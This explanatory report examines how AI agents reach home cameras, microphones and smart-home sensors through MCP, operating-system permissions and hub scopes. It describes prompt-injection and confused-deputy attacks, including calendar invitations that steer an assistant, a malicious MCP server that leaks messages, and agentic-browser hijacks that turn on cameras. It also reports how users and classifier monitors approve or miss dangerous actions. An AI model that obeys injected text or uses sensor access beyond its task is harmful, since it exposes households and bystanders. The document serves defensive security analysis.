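# Limiting AI agents' access to live cameras, microphones and sensor networks

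## What AI agents can sense, and where access can be refused

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, plans, acts through software tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents in much the same way, as models that serve a human user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Its example is an agent that searches recent emails for mentions of an event, summarises what happened and saves the summary to a file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives a definition shared by six national cyber agencies, which adds the data sources, memory and planning workflows that surround the model.

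The best-known tools for agents work on documents, code and websites, but others now reach cameras, microphones and household sensors. *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* (Bhutani, June 2026) describes connecting Anthropic's model Claude to a home server to sort out duplicate devices and broken automations. Three months later, Google began to let outside agents read and control the devices in a Google Home, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). Permissions, passwords, network rules and software design all limit what such an agent can see and hear, and most of these limits are older than language models.

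A home might have a doorbell camera, a living-room camera, a smart speaker, and a robot vacuum with its own camera and microphone. The owner reads and controls them through a hub, which is the app, cloud service or box that links a household to its connected devices. If the owner asks an agent to report when parcels arrive, the agent needs only the doorbell camera's parcel detections and their times. Security engineers use the term least privilege for granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. They call any access beyond that overprivilege, which here would include access to the living-room camera, the speaker or the vacuum.

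### From the owner's words to the camera and back

The owner types the request into an app, which passes it to the language model. The model can't see the front door directly. It can only produce text, including tool calls, which are structured requests such as "get the latest doorbell event". The agent and the hub need a shared protocol for the tool call to work. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling outside tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

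The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) uses a travel assistant to explain the remaining steps, which are the same for a parcel. A program beside the model, the MCP client, turns the tool call into an MCP message and sends it to an MCP server. The server matches the message to one of its tools, the tool runs, and the result returns along the same path. Google's *MCP Reference* describes the server as a proxy that translates an outside service's responses into a form the AI application can use. In some homes, the hub itself is the server. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, a page of instructions for owners of that hub, the agent connects directly to Home Assistant, which acts as the MCP server. The hub looks up what the doorbell recorded, and the model writes to the owner that a parcel came at ten past two.

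When the owner of home cameras asks an AI agent about parcels, the model chooses which tools to use. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. The model might check only the doorbell, or it might also check the living-room camera to see whether somebody has already carried the box inside. It can do both if the server offers both tools.

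A tool's reply to an agent can also vary in detail. Some hubs already store short descriptions of what a camera recorded. 9to5Google describes a filter that finds "Package seen" events in the history of Google's Nest cameras, and Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains how to open AI-written descriptions of recorded events. One such description would be enough to tell an agent whether a parcel has arrived. A tool that returns the whole clip also gives the agent images of the courier's face and the neighbour's car. If the agent runs in the cloud, that footage leaves the house. According to Home Assistant, Claude connects from the cloud even when the owner uses the desktop app, so the owner has to make the hub reachable from the internet.

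The hub has to check that the agent is allowed to make requests. Usually the owner logs in once and approves the connection, and a separate component, the authorization server, issues an access token, a digital credential that the client attaches to every request. The token's scope is the set of devices, data and actions that it covers. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server answers a missing, invalid or expired token with 401, the web's standard "unauthorized" code. If the token is genuine but its scope is too narrow, the server should answer with 403, "forbidden", and name the scopes that the request needs. It must also reject a token issued for a different server. A token limited to the parcel task would cover the doorbell's parcel events, and a request for the living-room camera would get a 403.

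Access controls are often looser in real deployments. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its rules, servers that run as local processes should skip the token procedure and take credentials from the computer's environment. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication, and that those which include it often don't separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it.

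Scopes also tend to grow. Under the 2026 rules, a client that acts for a user should respond to a 403 by requesting a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the missing ones. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that long tasks may "require additional privileges as new information becomes available". Agents do work this way, but it means that a client that starts with access to the doorbell can end up with access to devices throughout the house. The authorization server determines whether the owner sees a new consent screen along the way. Access can also grow without a request. When an owner links Google Home to the Gemini phone app, the link covers the devices that the account can reach, "including those added later", and Google's list of device types includes speakers and vacuums. An owner who linked the app to control the lights has therefore also linked any vacuum added months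 later.

### Why a live sensor differs from a file

The owner of a file can read it before deciding whether to grant access, but the owner of a camera has to decide without knowing what it will record, because the permission covers scenes that have not happened yet.

Many of those scenes contain bystanders, such as the courier or a child's friend in the living room, whom a sensor records although they neither own it nor agreed to its use. The MCP authorization rules make no provision for them. The client makes requests on behalf of a "resource owner", and the authorization server consults the user where necessary, but nobody consults the bystander. This gap comes from OAuth, the general web standard for lending one service access to another, on which MCP bases its scheme. The scheme suits a calendar or a photo library reasonably well, but suits a doorbell that faces a public pavement much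 less well.

A recording is also hard to take back. If an agent switches off the wrong light, the owner can switch it on again, but if it fetches the wrong clip, revoking its token only blocks further requests and does not delete the copy it already holds. Leaked files have the same problem, though the damage is sometimes easier to repair, since people can change a password or cancel a bank card. A recording may show a person's face, or that they were at home with a particular visitor on a particular evening, and they cannot change either of those.

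An agent whose scope excludes cameras can still learn about a household's routines from other devices. Constantin notes that the device history Google now offers to agents can show how many loads of laundry a household ran in a week and how long its lights stayed on. Neither figure is a secret, but a few months of such readings would probably give a fair idea of how many people live in the house, when they sleep and which days they are away. Even with the robot vacuum's camera covered, its log shows when the owner prefers to have the floor clear.

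### Three ways an agent reaches a sensor

An AI agent usually gains access to a home's sensors because the owner connects it, not through a break-in or deception. The danger is overprivilege, where the agent has more access than its task requires. By default, Home Assistant gives an agent every set of tools, including one that can read all devices, logs and history and perform any action. The owner can limit the agent to selected devices or to read-only tools. If the owner keeps the defaults, an agent asked about parcels can also look into the living room at any time without being asked.

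An outsider can also misuse a connection that the owner made. The outsider has no access to the doorbell, but the agent does, and it reads emails, web pages and messages that outsiders write. Instructions hidden in that material can steer the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Researchers have used a calendar invitation alone to make Google's assistant operate household devices. A program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who has none is known as a confused deputy. The NSA describes a case in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions were enough to make the agent's client expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. A stolen token gives an outsider similar access without the need to steer the agent. In both situations, the request reaches the hub with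 valid credentials, so there is no obvious reason for the hub to refuse it.

In a device takeover, a security flaw gives somebody control of a device or its feed without the owner's permission. The flaw may be an unchanged factory password, or a maker's cloud service that fails to check whether a device belongs to the person requesting access. The owner of a DJI Romo robot vacuum discovered a flaw of the second kind in early 2026, when one machine's credentials gave access to many strangers' machines. Any agent involved in a takeover belongs to the intruder, so the household in the parcel example could face this even if it had no agent of its own.

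A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, a careful consent screen does not protect a device that still uses its factory password, and patching a robot vacuum does not limit an agent whose owner gave it access to every tool in the house. One route can also make another easier. If an owner opens the hub to the internet so that a cloud agent can reach it, intruders can try to reach it too, and the hub's login and software then have to keep them out.

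### Four places to refuse a request

An enforcement point is a component that can refuse a request. The OpenID Foundation (2026), in a draft on authorization for MCP tools, uses the term for the MCP server or a gateway in front of it, which requests a decision from a separate service and then enforces it. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a wider range of locations, from hardware and operating systems to applications and networks, and argue that a system needs such points at several layers because hardening a single component is rarely sufficient. In a home, a request for sensor data can be refused at the device, on the network, at the hub or cloud service, or in the software that runs the agent.

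Access can be refused physically at the device. A cover over the indoor camera's lens, or a switch that cuts power to the speaker's microphone, stops careless agents, hijacked agents and intruders, but it also blocks the owner. A less restrictive option is the device's own software, which can require a password before streaming. However, the software cannot distinguish a parcel check from idle curiosity, because both arrive as a request for video.

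The network can also block traffic. A router might let the vacuum contact only its maker's servers, or reject all connections that start outside the home. Such rules help protect against takeover, but they do little to limit an agent that the owner has connected. That agent's requests use a route the owner has deliberately left open, and encryption normally prevents the router from distinguishing a short clip of a parcel from an hour of living-room footage.

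Unlike the network, the hub or cloud service can tell which client is requesting access, under which token and to which device. It can therefore enforce a rule that lets a client receive doorbell events but not view the indoor camera. However, a hub can refuse only the requests that pass through it, so its rules don't apply to somebody who reaches the vacuum directly or through a flaw in the maker's own cloud.

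The last place where access can be refused is the app that runs the agent. It can withhold tools from the model, keep a log, or stop and ask the owner. Home Assistant tells its users that Claude will ask for permission before it calls any tools. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision of the specification, required apps to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but stated that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The NSA adds that a server the owner has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without triggering a new approval. An intruder who brings their own agent is also unlikely to run it in an app that asks the household for consent.

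The model does not belong on this list, because the owner's instruction to look only at the doorbell just changes what the model tends to do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a probabilistic guard that correctly denies access 99 per cent of the time and leaves an attacker the remaining 1 per cent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about 95 per cent in three hundred. A correctly built scope check returns the same result on the three-hundredth attempt as on the first. Training a model to resist manipulation is still worthwhile, and Christodorescu and colleagues recommend it as one layer among several.

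Even a dependable check needs someone to decide what it should enforce, and this is harder for agents than for phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can judge the list at installation. An agent's needs depend on the user's latest request. An owner may ask about parcels in the morning, which doesn't require the living-room camera, and in the afternoon ask whether the dog is on the sofa, which does. A permission fixed in advance will be too wide for the first question or too narrow for the second. Christodorescu and colleagues treat as an open research question how to derive the right permissions from each new request when the agent's context may already contain text from strangers.

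## Camera and microphone permissions on phones, computers and browsers

Android, iOS, macOS and web browsers block each app or website from using the camera and microphone until the user approves its request. An agent often works through other programs, so the permission may be listed under one of those programs rather than the agent using the camera.

Camera and microphone permissions cover the device's own sensors. A phone's camera permission doesn't apply to video that reaches it over the network from a doorbell. macOS has separate settings for data from HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, and for contacting devices on the local network, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Managing privacy-protected devices*. An agent on a laptop could gain access to the laptop's camera and microphone, and if the owner opens the doorbell's feed on the same screen, the agent may be able to see that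 too.

### A request from declaration to revocation

Developers must declare that an app uses the camera before it can ask the user for access. On Android, they list the permission in the app's manifest, a file that describes the app to the system, according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*. Apple also requires a sentence of explanation, which appears in the prompt, and on a Mac the developer must add an entitlement, a capability built into the app. The system terminates an app that tries to use the camera without them, according to Apple's *Requesting authorization to capture and save media*. Websites make no such declaration, but browsers restrict which pages can ask. According to MDN's *MediaDevices*, the page must be loaded over a secure connection or from the computer itself. A frame from another site inside that page can't ask unless the main page allows it.

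Android draws the permission prompt itself, and the app cannot alter it. Since Android 11, prompts for the camera, microphone or location have included the option "Only this time", and if the user refuses the same permission twice, the app can't bring up the prompt again. Apple's alert shows the developer's explanation and buttons to agree or refuse. Browsers must ask the user at least the first time a site requests the camera, and may then offer to remember the answer for that site.

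A user's answer to a request for camera or microphone access usually applies to later uses too. Apple's systems store the answer and don't show the alert again. On Android, a one-time grant lasts while the app is on the screen and for a short period afterwards. It lasts longer if the app has started a foreground service, a task that keeps running when the user switches to something else. An agent app that keeps such a service running could hold a "one-time" grant throughout a long job. Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has used for a few months, but this wouldn't affect an assistant in daily use.

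An indicator shows when a camera or microphone is on. iPhones display a green dot for the camera and an orange one for the microphone alone, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Android 12 and later versions show an icon that shrinks to a dot, and Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators* sets a minimum display time of five seconds so that even very brief use is visible. Tapping the indicator shows the app's name. On supported phones, the Privacy Dashboard shows a timeline of which apps used the camera. Browsers must also mark a site that has permission but is not recording. Firefox does this with a grey icon, which turns red and pulses during recording.

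Users can revoke an app's permission in the settings, and Android then stops the app's process. Mac owners can switch off an app's access but can't delete its entry from the camera or microphone list. To clear out old entries, they have to reset the whole category and approve the apps they want again. Android also has a switch that cuts off all apps at once. According to Google's *Explain access to more sensitive information*, the apps keep running but receive a blank picture or silence. This switch is more useful than searching through a list of apps when an owner wants to be sure that no agent is listening to a private conversation.

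A stored permission records which app may use which sensor, but not for what purpose. An owner who lets an assistant use the microphone for dictation therefore also lets it use the microphone for anything else while the permission lasts.

### What shutters, switches and indicator lights add

A shutter over the lens blocks the camera's view for every program, including the owner's agent, but it does not block sound. Apple laptops with Apple processors, and later Intel models with the T2 security chip, have a hardware disconnect that cuts off the microphone when the lid is closed. The Eclectic Light Company notes that this disconnect cannot be overridden. Both protections depend on someone remembering to close the shutter or the lid.

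Indicator lights warn people that a camera is on but don't block access to it, so their value depends on whether an intruder can use the camera without lighting them. If the light shares a power circuit with the camera, software can't easily turn on the camera without the light. A dot on the display seems less trustworthy because software draws it, and an intruder who controls the operating system might be able to remove it.

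Apple addressed this problem in the MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop that has an on-screen camera indicator instead of a separate light. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that untrusted software cannot turn on the camera without lighting the indicator, even with the highest privileges in macOS. The developer Guilherme Rambo, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that the indicator runs in a part of the chip separate from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and draws directly onto the screen hardware. Rambo calls it "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". John Gruber had assumed in a review that dedicated lights were much safer, but withdrew the assumption in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026). Apple and Rambo describe the design but do not report any attempt to defeat it.

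Even a camera light that never fails is of limited help with agents. The same green light comes on whether the user is on a video call or an agent has decided to look around the room. Someone also has to be there to notice it, and people often leave agents to work while they do something else. If a living-room camera records all day, its light is always on, and the household can't tell from it who is watching.

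### How an agent can use another program's permission

An agent doesn't always need its own camera or microphone permission, because it may run inside a program that already has one. Other programs may also be able to use that permission. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-45599 Detail*, once a Mac user had given Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, access to the camera or microphone, any program on the machine could use it too. The flaw let other programs load their own code into Cursor, and version 0.41.0 fixed it.

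A related flaw, made public in August 2025, was a misconfiguration that let a program already on the Mac, without special privileges, run code under the permissions the user had given Cursor. If that code requested further access, the prompt appeared in Cursor's name, so the user would have had little reason for suspicion. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-9190* (2025), Cursor's maintainers decided not to fix the flaw because their threat model excludes attackers who are already on the machine. That position is common in software security, but it suits agents poorly because they often install and run other people's code on the owner's machine. The weakness also occurs outside AI products. CERT Polska (2025), the Polish computer emergency team that coordinated the disclosure, listed flaws in five other Mac apps alongside Cursor's, including the image editor GIMP.

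An agent that operates the screen can use the camera without having camera permission itself. It looks at images of the display and moves the pointer or presses keys as a person would. This requires permission to record the screen and control the computer, and macOS lists screen recording separately from the camera. With those permissions, the agent can open an app that already has camera access, as happened when researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant start a video call. The operating system allows this because the app is approved to use the camera. If the app shows the picture in a window, the agent can view it through the screen recording without ever appearing in the list of camera users. An agent that can press buttons might also answer a permission prompt meant for the owner, unless the system rejects simulated clicks on its own dialogs.

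Browser makers have meanwhile begun to rely more on clicks as evidence of what the user wants. Viana and Le (2026), in *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element*, describe a camera and microphone button for web pages that Chrome controls from version 151 onwards. A site can't disguise the request by making the button transparent or distorting it. Because the prompt appears only after a physical tap, Chrome treats the tap as a trusted sign of intent and skips some of the automatic blocking it applies to other requests. This is a sensible defence against deceptive websites, but Viana and Le don't discuss agents that click on the user's behalf. An agent's click is weaker evidence that a person wanted the camera on.

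Agentic browsers, which have a built-in AI assistant, can give that assistant more access than any website gets. In Chrome, the Gemini assistant runs in a side panel that can take screenshots, read local files and use the camera and microphone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a privilege-escalation flaw that let a malicious browser extension with only basic permissions run its own code inside the panel and gain the panel's access. The extension could then turn on the camera and microphone without triggering a consent prompt, because Chrome had already given the panel access to both. The user only had to open Gemini. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026.

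Other flaws in agentic browsers are relevant to camera access even though they did not involve cameras. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers that leaked data from one site to another. Ordinary browsers keep sites apart, and camera permissions depend on that separation because they are stored by site. If a hostile page can steer the agent to a video-call site that the user approved last year, the old permission could be used for a new purpose. After researchers disclosed flaws in Perplexity's Comet browser in March 2026, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told SiliconANGLE (2026) that attackers can hijack such an agent, "inheriting whatever access it has been granted". Perplexity fixed the underlying problem and added stricter confirmation for sensitive actions, which helps only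 if users read what they confirm.

### Do people read the prompts?

Studies of Android users in 2012 found that people often granted too many permissions or too few because they misunderstood the request, were misled by the interface or had grown tired of deciding. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and later research on voice assistants, whose users wanted control but disliked frequent interruptions.

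The design of a permission request also affects whether people grant it. When Cisco tested an early version of Chrome's new button, people who had first refused access to the camera or microphone later granted it more than 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent with the old prompts. Many had probably refused by mistake and wanted their video call to work, so the new button may well have brought their settings closer to what they wanted. Still, a shift that large makes it hard to treat any single yes or no as a settled preference.

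AI agents increase the number of permission prompts people see. When people stop paying close attention to what they approve, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands an agent proposes are routine and should be approved.

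Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were probably less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic replacement for the prompts. The commands concerned code, and people might look more carefully at a request to open the living-room camera, though perhaps not at frequent requests to check the doorbell.

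However, when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. This may be because they pay attention to questions that come up rarely and concern what the agent means to do. For the parcel task, that would favour asking once whether the agent may check the doorbell for deliveries this week, rather than prompting at every check.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky, reviews each tool call in place of the user. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and its performance did not decline over a session. In separate tests, it still missed 7 per cent of attacks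 by the safety company Apollo Research after improvements.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to sensors. The Claude Code classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An agent that looks through an indoor camera the owner has connected deletes nothing and may send nothing to a stranger, so the classifier could treat this as harmless. Anthropic has added rules about where an agent may read and share confidential information, which might catch an attempt to post a clip elsewhere.

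### Predicting what the owner would say

Wu and colleagues tried to predict whether a particular person would allow an action, which a general safety check for dangerous actions does not do. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read requests such as booking a flight, chose the tools and data that the assistant would need, and then decided whether it could share particular items. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task did not require.

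All but 3 per cent of the participants shared something unnecessary, and nobody made the appropriate choice on every item. When people wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. They were more careful with details that sounded sensitive, such as passport information.

The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. A language model received a person's earlier decisions, along with their age group, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program looked for participants with similar answers, much as a film service recommends titles, and passed its most confident predictions to the language model. The combined system predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent with no history of the person's decisions, and 77.7 per cent with a history from one to four requests.

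When the system answered only if it was highly confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time, but it answered only 25.9 per cent of requests. If an owner's agent made 200 requests, the system would decide about 52 of them, get about three wrong, and leave the other 148 to the owner. If the system decided all 200, it would get about 30 wrong, or about 66 for a new user without any history.

Some of these errors would only be a nuisance, such as refusing to switch on a lamp. In others, the system would share something against the owner's wishes. When the system made every decision, it approved 15.2 per cent of the items that participants had said they would never share. This kind of error would matter more with a camera, because footage is hard to take back.

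The test was also easier than daily life because Wu and colleagues scored only permanent answers, leaving out those where the participant wanted to be asked again. The accuracy figures therefore cover only requests on which participants had already made up their minds, which on average were fewer than half. And because the system learns from people's choices, even a perfectly accurate version would reproduce their habit of sharing too much.

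The study's 21 tools included no cameras, microphones or other live sensors, and the only smart-home tool controlled lighting. Accuracy in the smart-home category was 80.1 per cent, the lowest of the eight categories, mostly because the system refused things that people would have allowed. Participants judged named items such as an address or a bank account number. A camera's future footage can't be itemised like that, so accurate predictions about addresses are weak evidence that predictions about video would be accurate.

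### People whom nobody asks

Even a system that predicted the owner's wishes perfectly would have no information about the wishes of other people in the room. Apple's alert, Android's dialog and the browser prompt all go to whoever is using the device, and so does every approval request from an agent.

The device's owner may not be thinking of anyone else when the prompt appears. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues withheld a child's name in 65.1 per cent of requests, which suggests that people protect others when a request makes clear whose information it involves. A camera prompt gives the name of the app and perhaps a line about video calls, but it doesn't identify who may be recorded, and a child may walk into view after the owner has granted access.

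Housemates are in the strongest position of those affected because they can talk to the owner and might agree on rules, such as no agent access to shared rooms. But they often can't enforce those rules if the cameras are on someone else's account. Guests may not know that a camera is there, let alone that an agent can access it. A host can tell them and use a shutter or the device-wide switch while they visit. These measures protect guests from the phone or laptop in the room, but not from a separate home camera.

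In 2018 Das, Degeling and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues cite, described personalised privacy assistants for networked devices. The assistant runs on a visitor's phone, uses a registry to show which sensors are nearby and what they collect, and passes on the visitor's choices where the sensor's owner offers any. This gives the person being recorded some control, but only if owners register their devices and respect those choices. A household that hasn't told guests about its cameras seems unlikely to register them.

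Passers-by are harder to protect by any of these means. A courier is at the door for half a minute and cannot reasonably negotiate with the owner of every doorbell on the street. An indicator light gives some notice, but by the time the courier sees it, the camera has already recorded them. Any protection has to come from choices the owner makes beforehand, such as angling the doorbell away from the pavement or sending the agent a message that a parcel has arrived instead of the video.

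## Permissions in smart-home hubs and their agent connections

A phone's camera permission doesn't cover a doorbell camera, so the hub has to control which programs can use it. Hubs have controlled outside apps' access to devices for more than a decade, and the best-known study of how well they do it predates today's AI agents.

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined Samsung's smart-home platform, SmartThings, which had more apps than any rival and supported motion sensors, fire alarms and door locks. Because the apps ran on a cloud service that outsiders could not inspect, the researchers analysed the source code of 499 apps, comparing the device operations each app was allowed to perform with those its code used. They also wrote test apps to uncover undocumented features of the platform.

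SmartThings grouped device operations into "capabilities". An app asked for a capability, and the owner picked a device that had it. Many capabilities were too broad. The lock capability, for example, covered both locking and unlocking, so an app that locked the door at night could also unlock it. In the study, 55 per cent of the apps did not use every operation in the capabilities they requested. The platform also gave each app access to all of the chosen device's capabilities, and 42 per cent of the apps received some they had not requested. An app could have both problems. In many cases its developer could not have avoided them, according to a passage from the study quoted by Pindrop, a voice-security company.

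To show what the extra access could do, the researchers built an app disguised as a battery monitor. It requested access to a lock's battery level but could also read the lock's PIN codes. In other demonstrations, they planted a new door code, turned off the home's vacation mode and set off a false fire alarm. The attack that opened a lock remotely also required the owner to click on a malicious link.

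SecurityWeek reported at the time that SmartThings said it had taken steps to address the flaws but played down the risk. Samsung later retired the system that hosted these apps. Outside developers now run their own code and contact SmartThings over the web with an access token. The token's scopes separate permission to read a device from permission to send it commands. A battery monitor therefore no longer needs permission to send commands, but the same permission covers both locking and unlocking a door, since both are commands.

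The SmartThings researchers could measure overprivilege because each app had fixed code to compare with its permissions. *Building Practical Security Systems for the Post-app Smart Home*, the abstract of a university talk, describes how this kind of code inspection became a major research field, first for phones and then for smart homes. Code inspection doesn't work for an agent, because the model chooses its tool calls while it runs. The owner could still use a log of those calls to find and remove permissions the agent never used.

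### How Google asks for consent

Outside apps reach devices in a Google Home through a set of programming interfaces called the Home APIs. According to Google's *Permissions API*, the owner chooses a Google Account, a home, and then the types of device the app may use. For types Google considers sensitive, the owner can also choose individual devices. In Google's example, an owner with three locks gives an app access to only one. If the owner withholds a device type, the app can't read those devices, control them or use them in automations.

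The choice also depends on whether Google has verified the app. To get an app verified, its developer must register it, get approval for particular device types and complete a brand check. The app can then request access only to those types, so an app approved for lamps can't request access to cameras.

An unverified app, which Google intends for testing, gets access to every device in the home that belongs to a supported type. Only people the developer has registered as testers, up to 100, can approve it. This protects the public from unreviewed apps, but it does little for an owner who privately connects their own agent, because that owner is both developer and tester and the connection gets the broadest access. Google can also remove an integration that breaks its developer policies and close the accounts of serious or repeat offenders, but these penalties offer little protection to an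 owner who is also the developer.

Even a verified app can get more access than it needs, because one device type covers many functions. Google's *Release notes* (2026) show how much an app can now do with cameras and doorbells. In September 2025, Google added live video, two-way talk and the ability to start and stop recording. In December it added settings for night vision and the status light. In April 2026 it let apps set up detection zones and choose between continuous recording, event recording and no history. Google also announced in May 2025 that it would offer outside apps its AI descriptions of footage and a search of camera history.

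Doorbells are a separate device type, so an owner can approve the doorbell and refuse the living-room camera. But an app that only checks for parcels needs the same approval as one that streams video from the doorstep and talks to visitors. SmartThings had the same problem when it used one permission for both locking and unlocking. The approval may also widen over time. Unless Google asks the owner again, consent given in autumn 2025 would seem to cover functions that Google added the following spring.

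Automations have their own permission rules. An app can create an automation that gives Google's assistant a free-form command, such as "play some music". Google allows this only if the app has access to all the user's devices except cameras, presumably because the command could affect any of them. An automation can also start when somebody says a particular phrase, and the app doesn't need permission for the speaker that hears it. If the automation switches on a lamp that the app can read, the app could learn that someone had said the phrase. This leak is minor, but it means the list of approved devices doesn't fully describe what an app can find out.

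### Google Home MCP

On 16 September 2026, Google announced Home MCP, a server that connects outside agents to a Google Home. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home* (Li, 2026) lists Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and Google's own Antigravity among the compatible agents. Any other agent that can call MCP tools can also connect. Early access is in English only and limited to US subscribers to the $20-a-month Advanced tier of Google Home Premium. *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* (Bonk, 2026) reported that subscribers would receive it "in the coming weeks".

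Connecting an agent through Google's Home API is closer to software development than to pairing a speaker. According to Constantin, the owner creates a project on Google's cloud platform, enables the API, sets up a consent screen, obtains credentials for the agent and publishes the result as an app. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. This is easier, but the agent then helps to arrange its own access, and an owner who doesn't understand the steps will find it hard to check the result.

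A private project of this kind resembles an unverified app. If Google applies the rules for unverified apps to it, the agent would get access to every supported device in the home. This is consistent with Constantin's report that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history, from Nest doorbells to light bulbs.

Google's examples come from early testers. An agent can summarise footage from several cameras, and a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. An agent can also announce through a speaker that it has finished a long job, or build a dashboard to replace the Google Home app's screens.

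The camera examples for Home MCP use recorded footage. Apps built on the Home APIs can show live video, but that doesn't establish whether Home MCP offers it to agents. Google describes a per-device choice for locks, but owners can't assume they will be able to exclude a single camera in the same way. PyPI's *Google Home / Nest MCP Server*, a page in a public library of Python software, describes an unofficial connector that gives agents access to Nest camera streams through an older Google interface. An owner who installs it could give an agent live video even if Home MCP doesn't offer it.

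Google says in its release notes that Home MCP lets personal agents interact with the home "safely", but in its set-up guide, which Constantin quotes, it warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. This warning is more useful, because Google controls the server but not the outside model that generates the requests. However, the warning leaves owners to judge how reliable their agent is, and most have little information to base that on.

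### Why block the lock but not the camera?

Home MCP lets agents summarise camera recordings but not unlock doors. This choice makes sense because unlocking a door for the wrong person could lead to a burglary or an assault within minutes, and owners rarely need an agent to do it. An agent that couldn't read the home's history, however, would be much less useful.

Fernandes and colleagues made a similar argument in 2016, suggesting that platforms should group device operations by risk as well as by function. In their example, switching an oven off at the wrong time may leave food uncooked, but switching it on could start a fire.

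The hub can also easily enforce a block on unlocking, because the command has to pass through Google's server, which can refuse it every time. The hub can't control a clip once the agent has received it. The agent may have tools for sending email or posting to websites, and the hub can't monitor how the agent uses them. If the footage shouldn't leave the household, the hub's only reliable option is to withhold it from the agent.

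An AI agent can cause harm just by reading smart-home data, although security tools often treat reading as safer than acting. PolicyLayer's *get_history*, a vendor's assessment of a tool that retrieves past device states from Home Assistant, rates the tool as low risk on the grounds that "an AI agent cannot cause harm by querying logs or past states". That is nearly true of a lamp's past brightness, but a long enough history can reveal a family's routine, and a clip of children coming home from school may also show that they are alone.

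Read access can also make a physical break-in easier. Anyone with the codes stolen by the SmartThings battery monitor could have used them at the door, without the monitor sending the lock a command. A camera that faces a keypad might also reveal a code. An agent that can speak through a living-room speaker could ask someone in the house to open the door.

Whether camera access or control of the door lock is the greater risk depends on what else the agent can do. If it runs on the owner's computer and can't send anything out, camera summaries add little danger, and unlocking the door is clearly the greater risk. If it reads emails from strangers and can reply to them, the footage may be the greater risk. An attacker who manipulated the agent once could get weeks of clips, and the household might never notice. Accounting for this difference would take a policy that depends on the task, rather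 than a fixed block on one command.

### Home Assistant's exposure settings

Home Assistant gives owners finer control than consent by device type does. It divides each device into entities, which are individual readings or controls. A doorbell might have separate entities for video, motion and battery level. The owner chooses which entities to expose to assistants, so an agent could learn of motion at the door without seeing the video. An owner can also hide one camera and expose the rest.

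This control takes effort, because a home with 30 devices can easily have more than a hundred entities. It also works only if the owner changes the default, which gives an agent every set of tools.

The exposure settings may not limit everything an agent can do with its credentials. Home Assistant's access tokens have traditionally carried all the rights of the user account that created them, so an agent that can run its own code and read its token might contact the hub through another interface where the exposure settings don't apply. Giving the agent a separate account without administrator rights would limit the damage, but that account might still be able to view the cameras.

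Some unofficial connectors offer even broader access. jango-blockchained's *Tools Overview* documents a community-built MCP server for Home Assistant whose tools manage automations, add-ons and software packages as well as devices. A tool that installs add-ons could give an agent more power than access to any one camera would, because it can change the software on the hub that is supposed to enforce the owner's settings.

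### Access lists on the device

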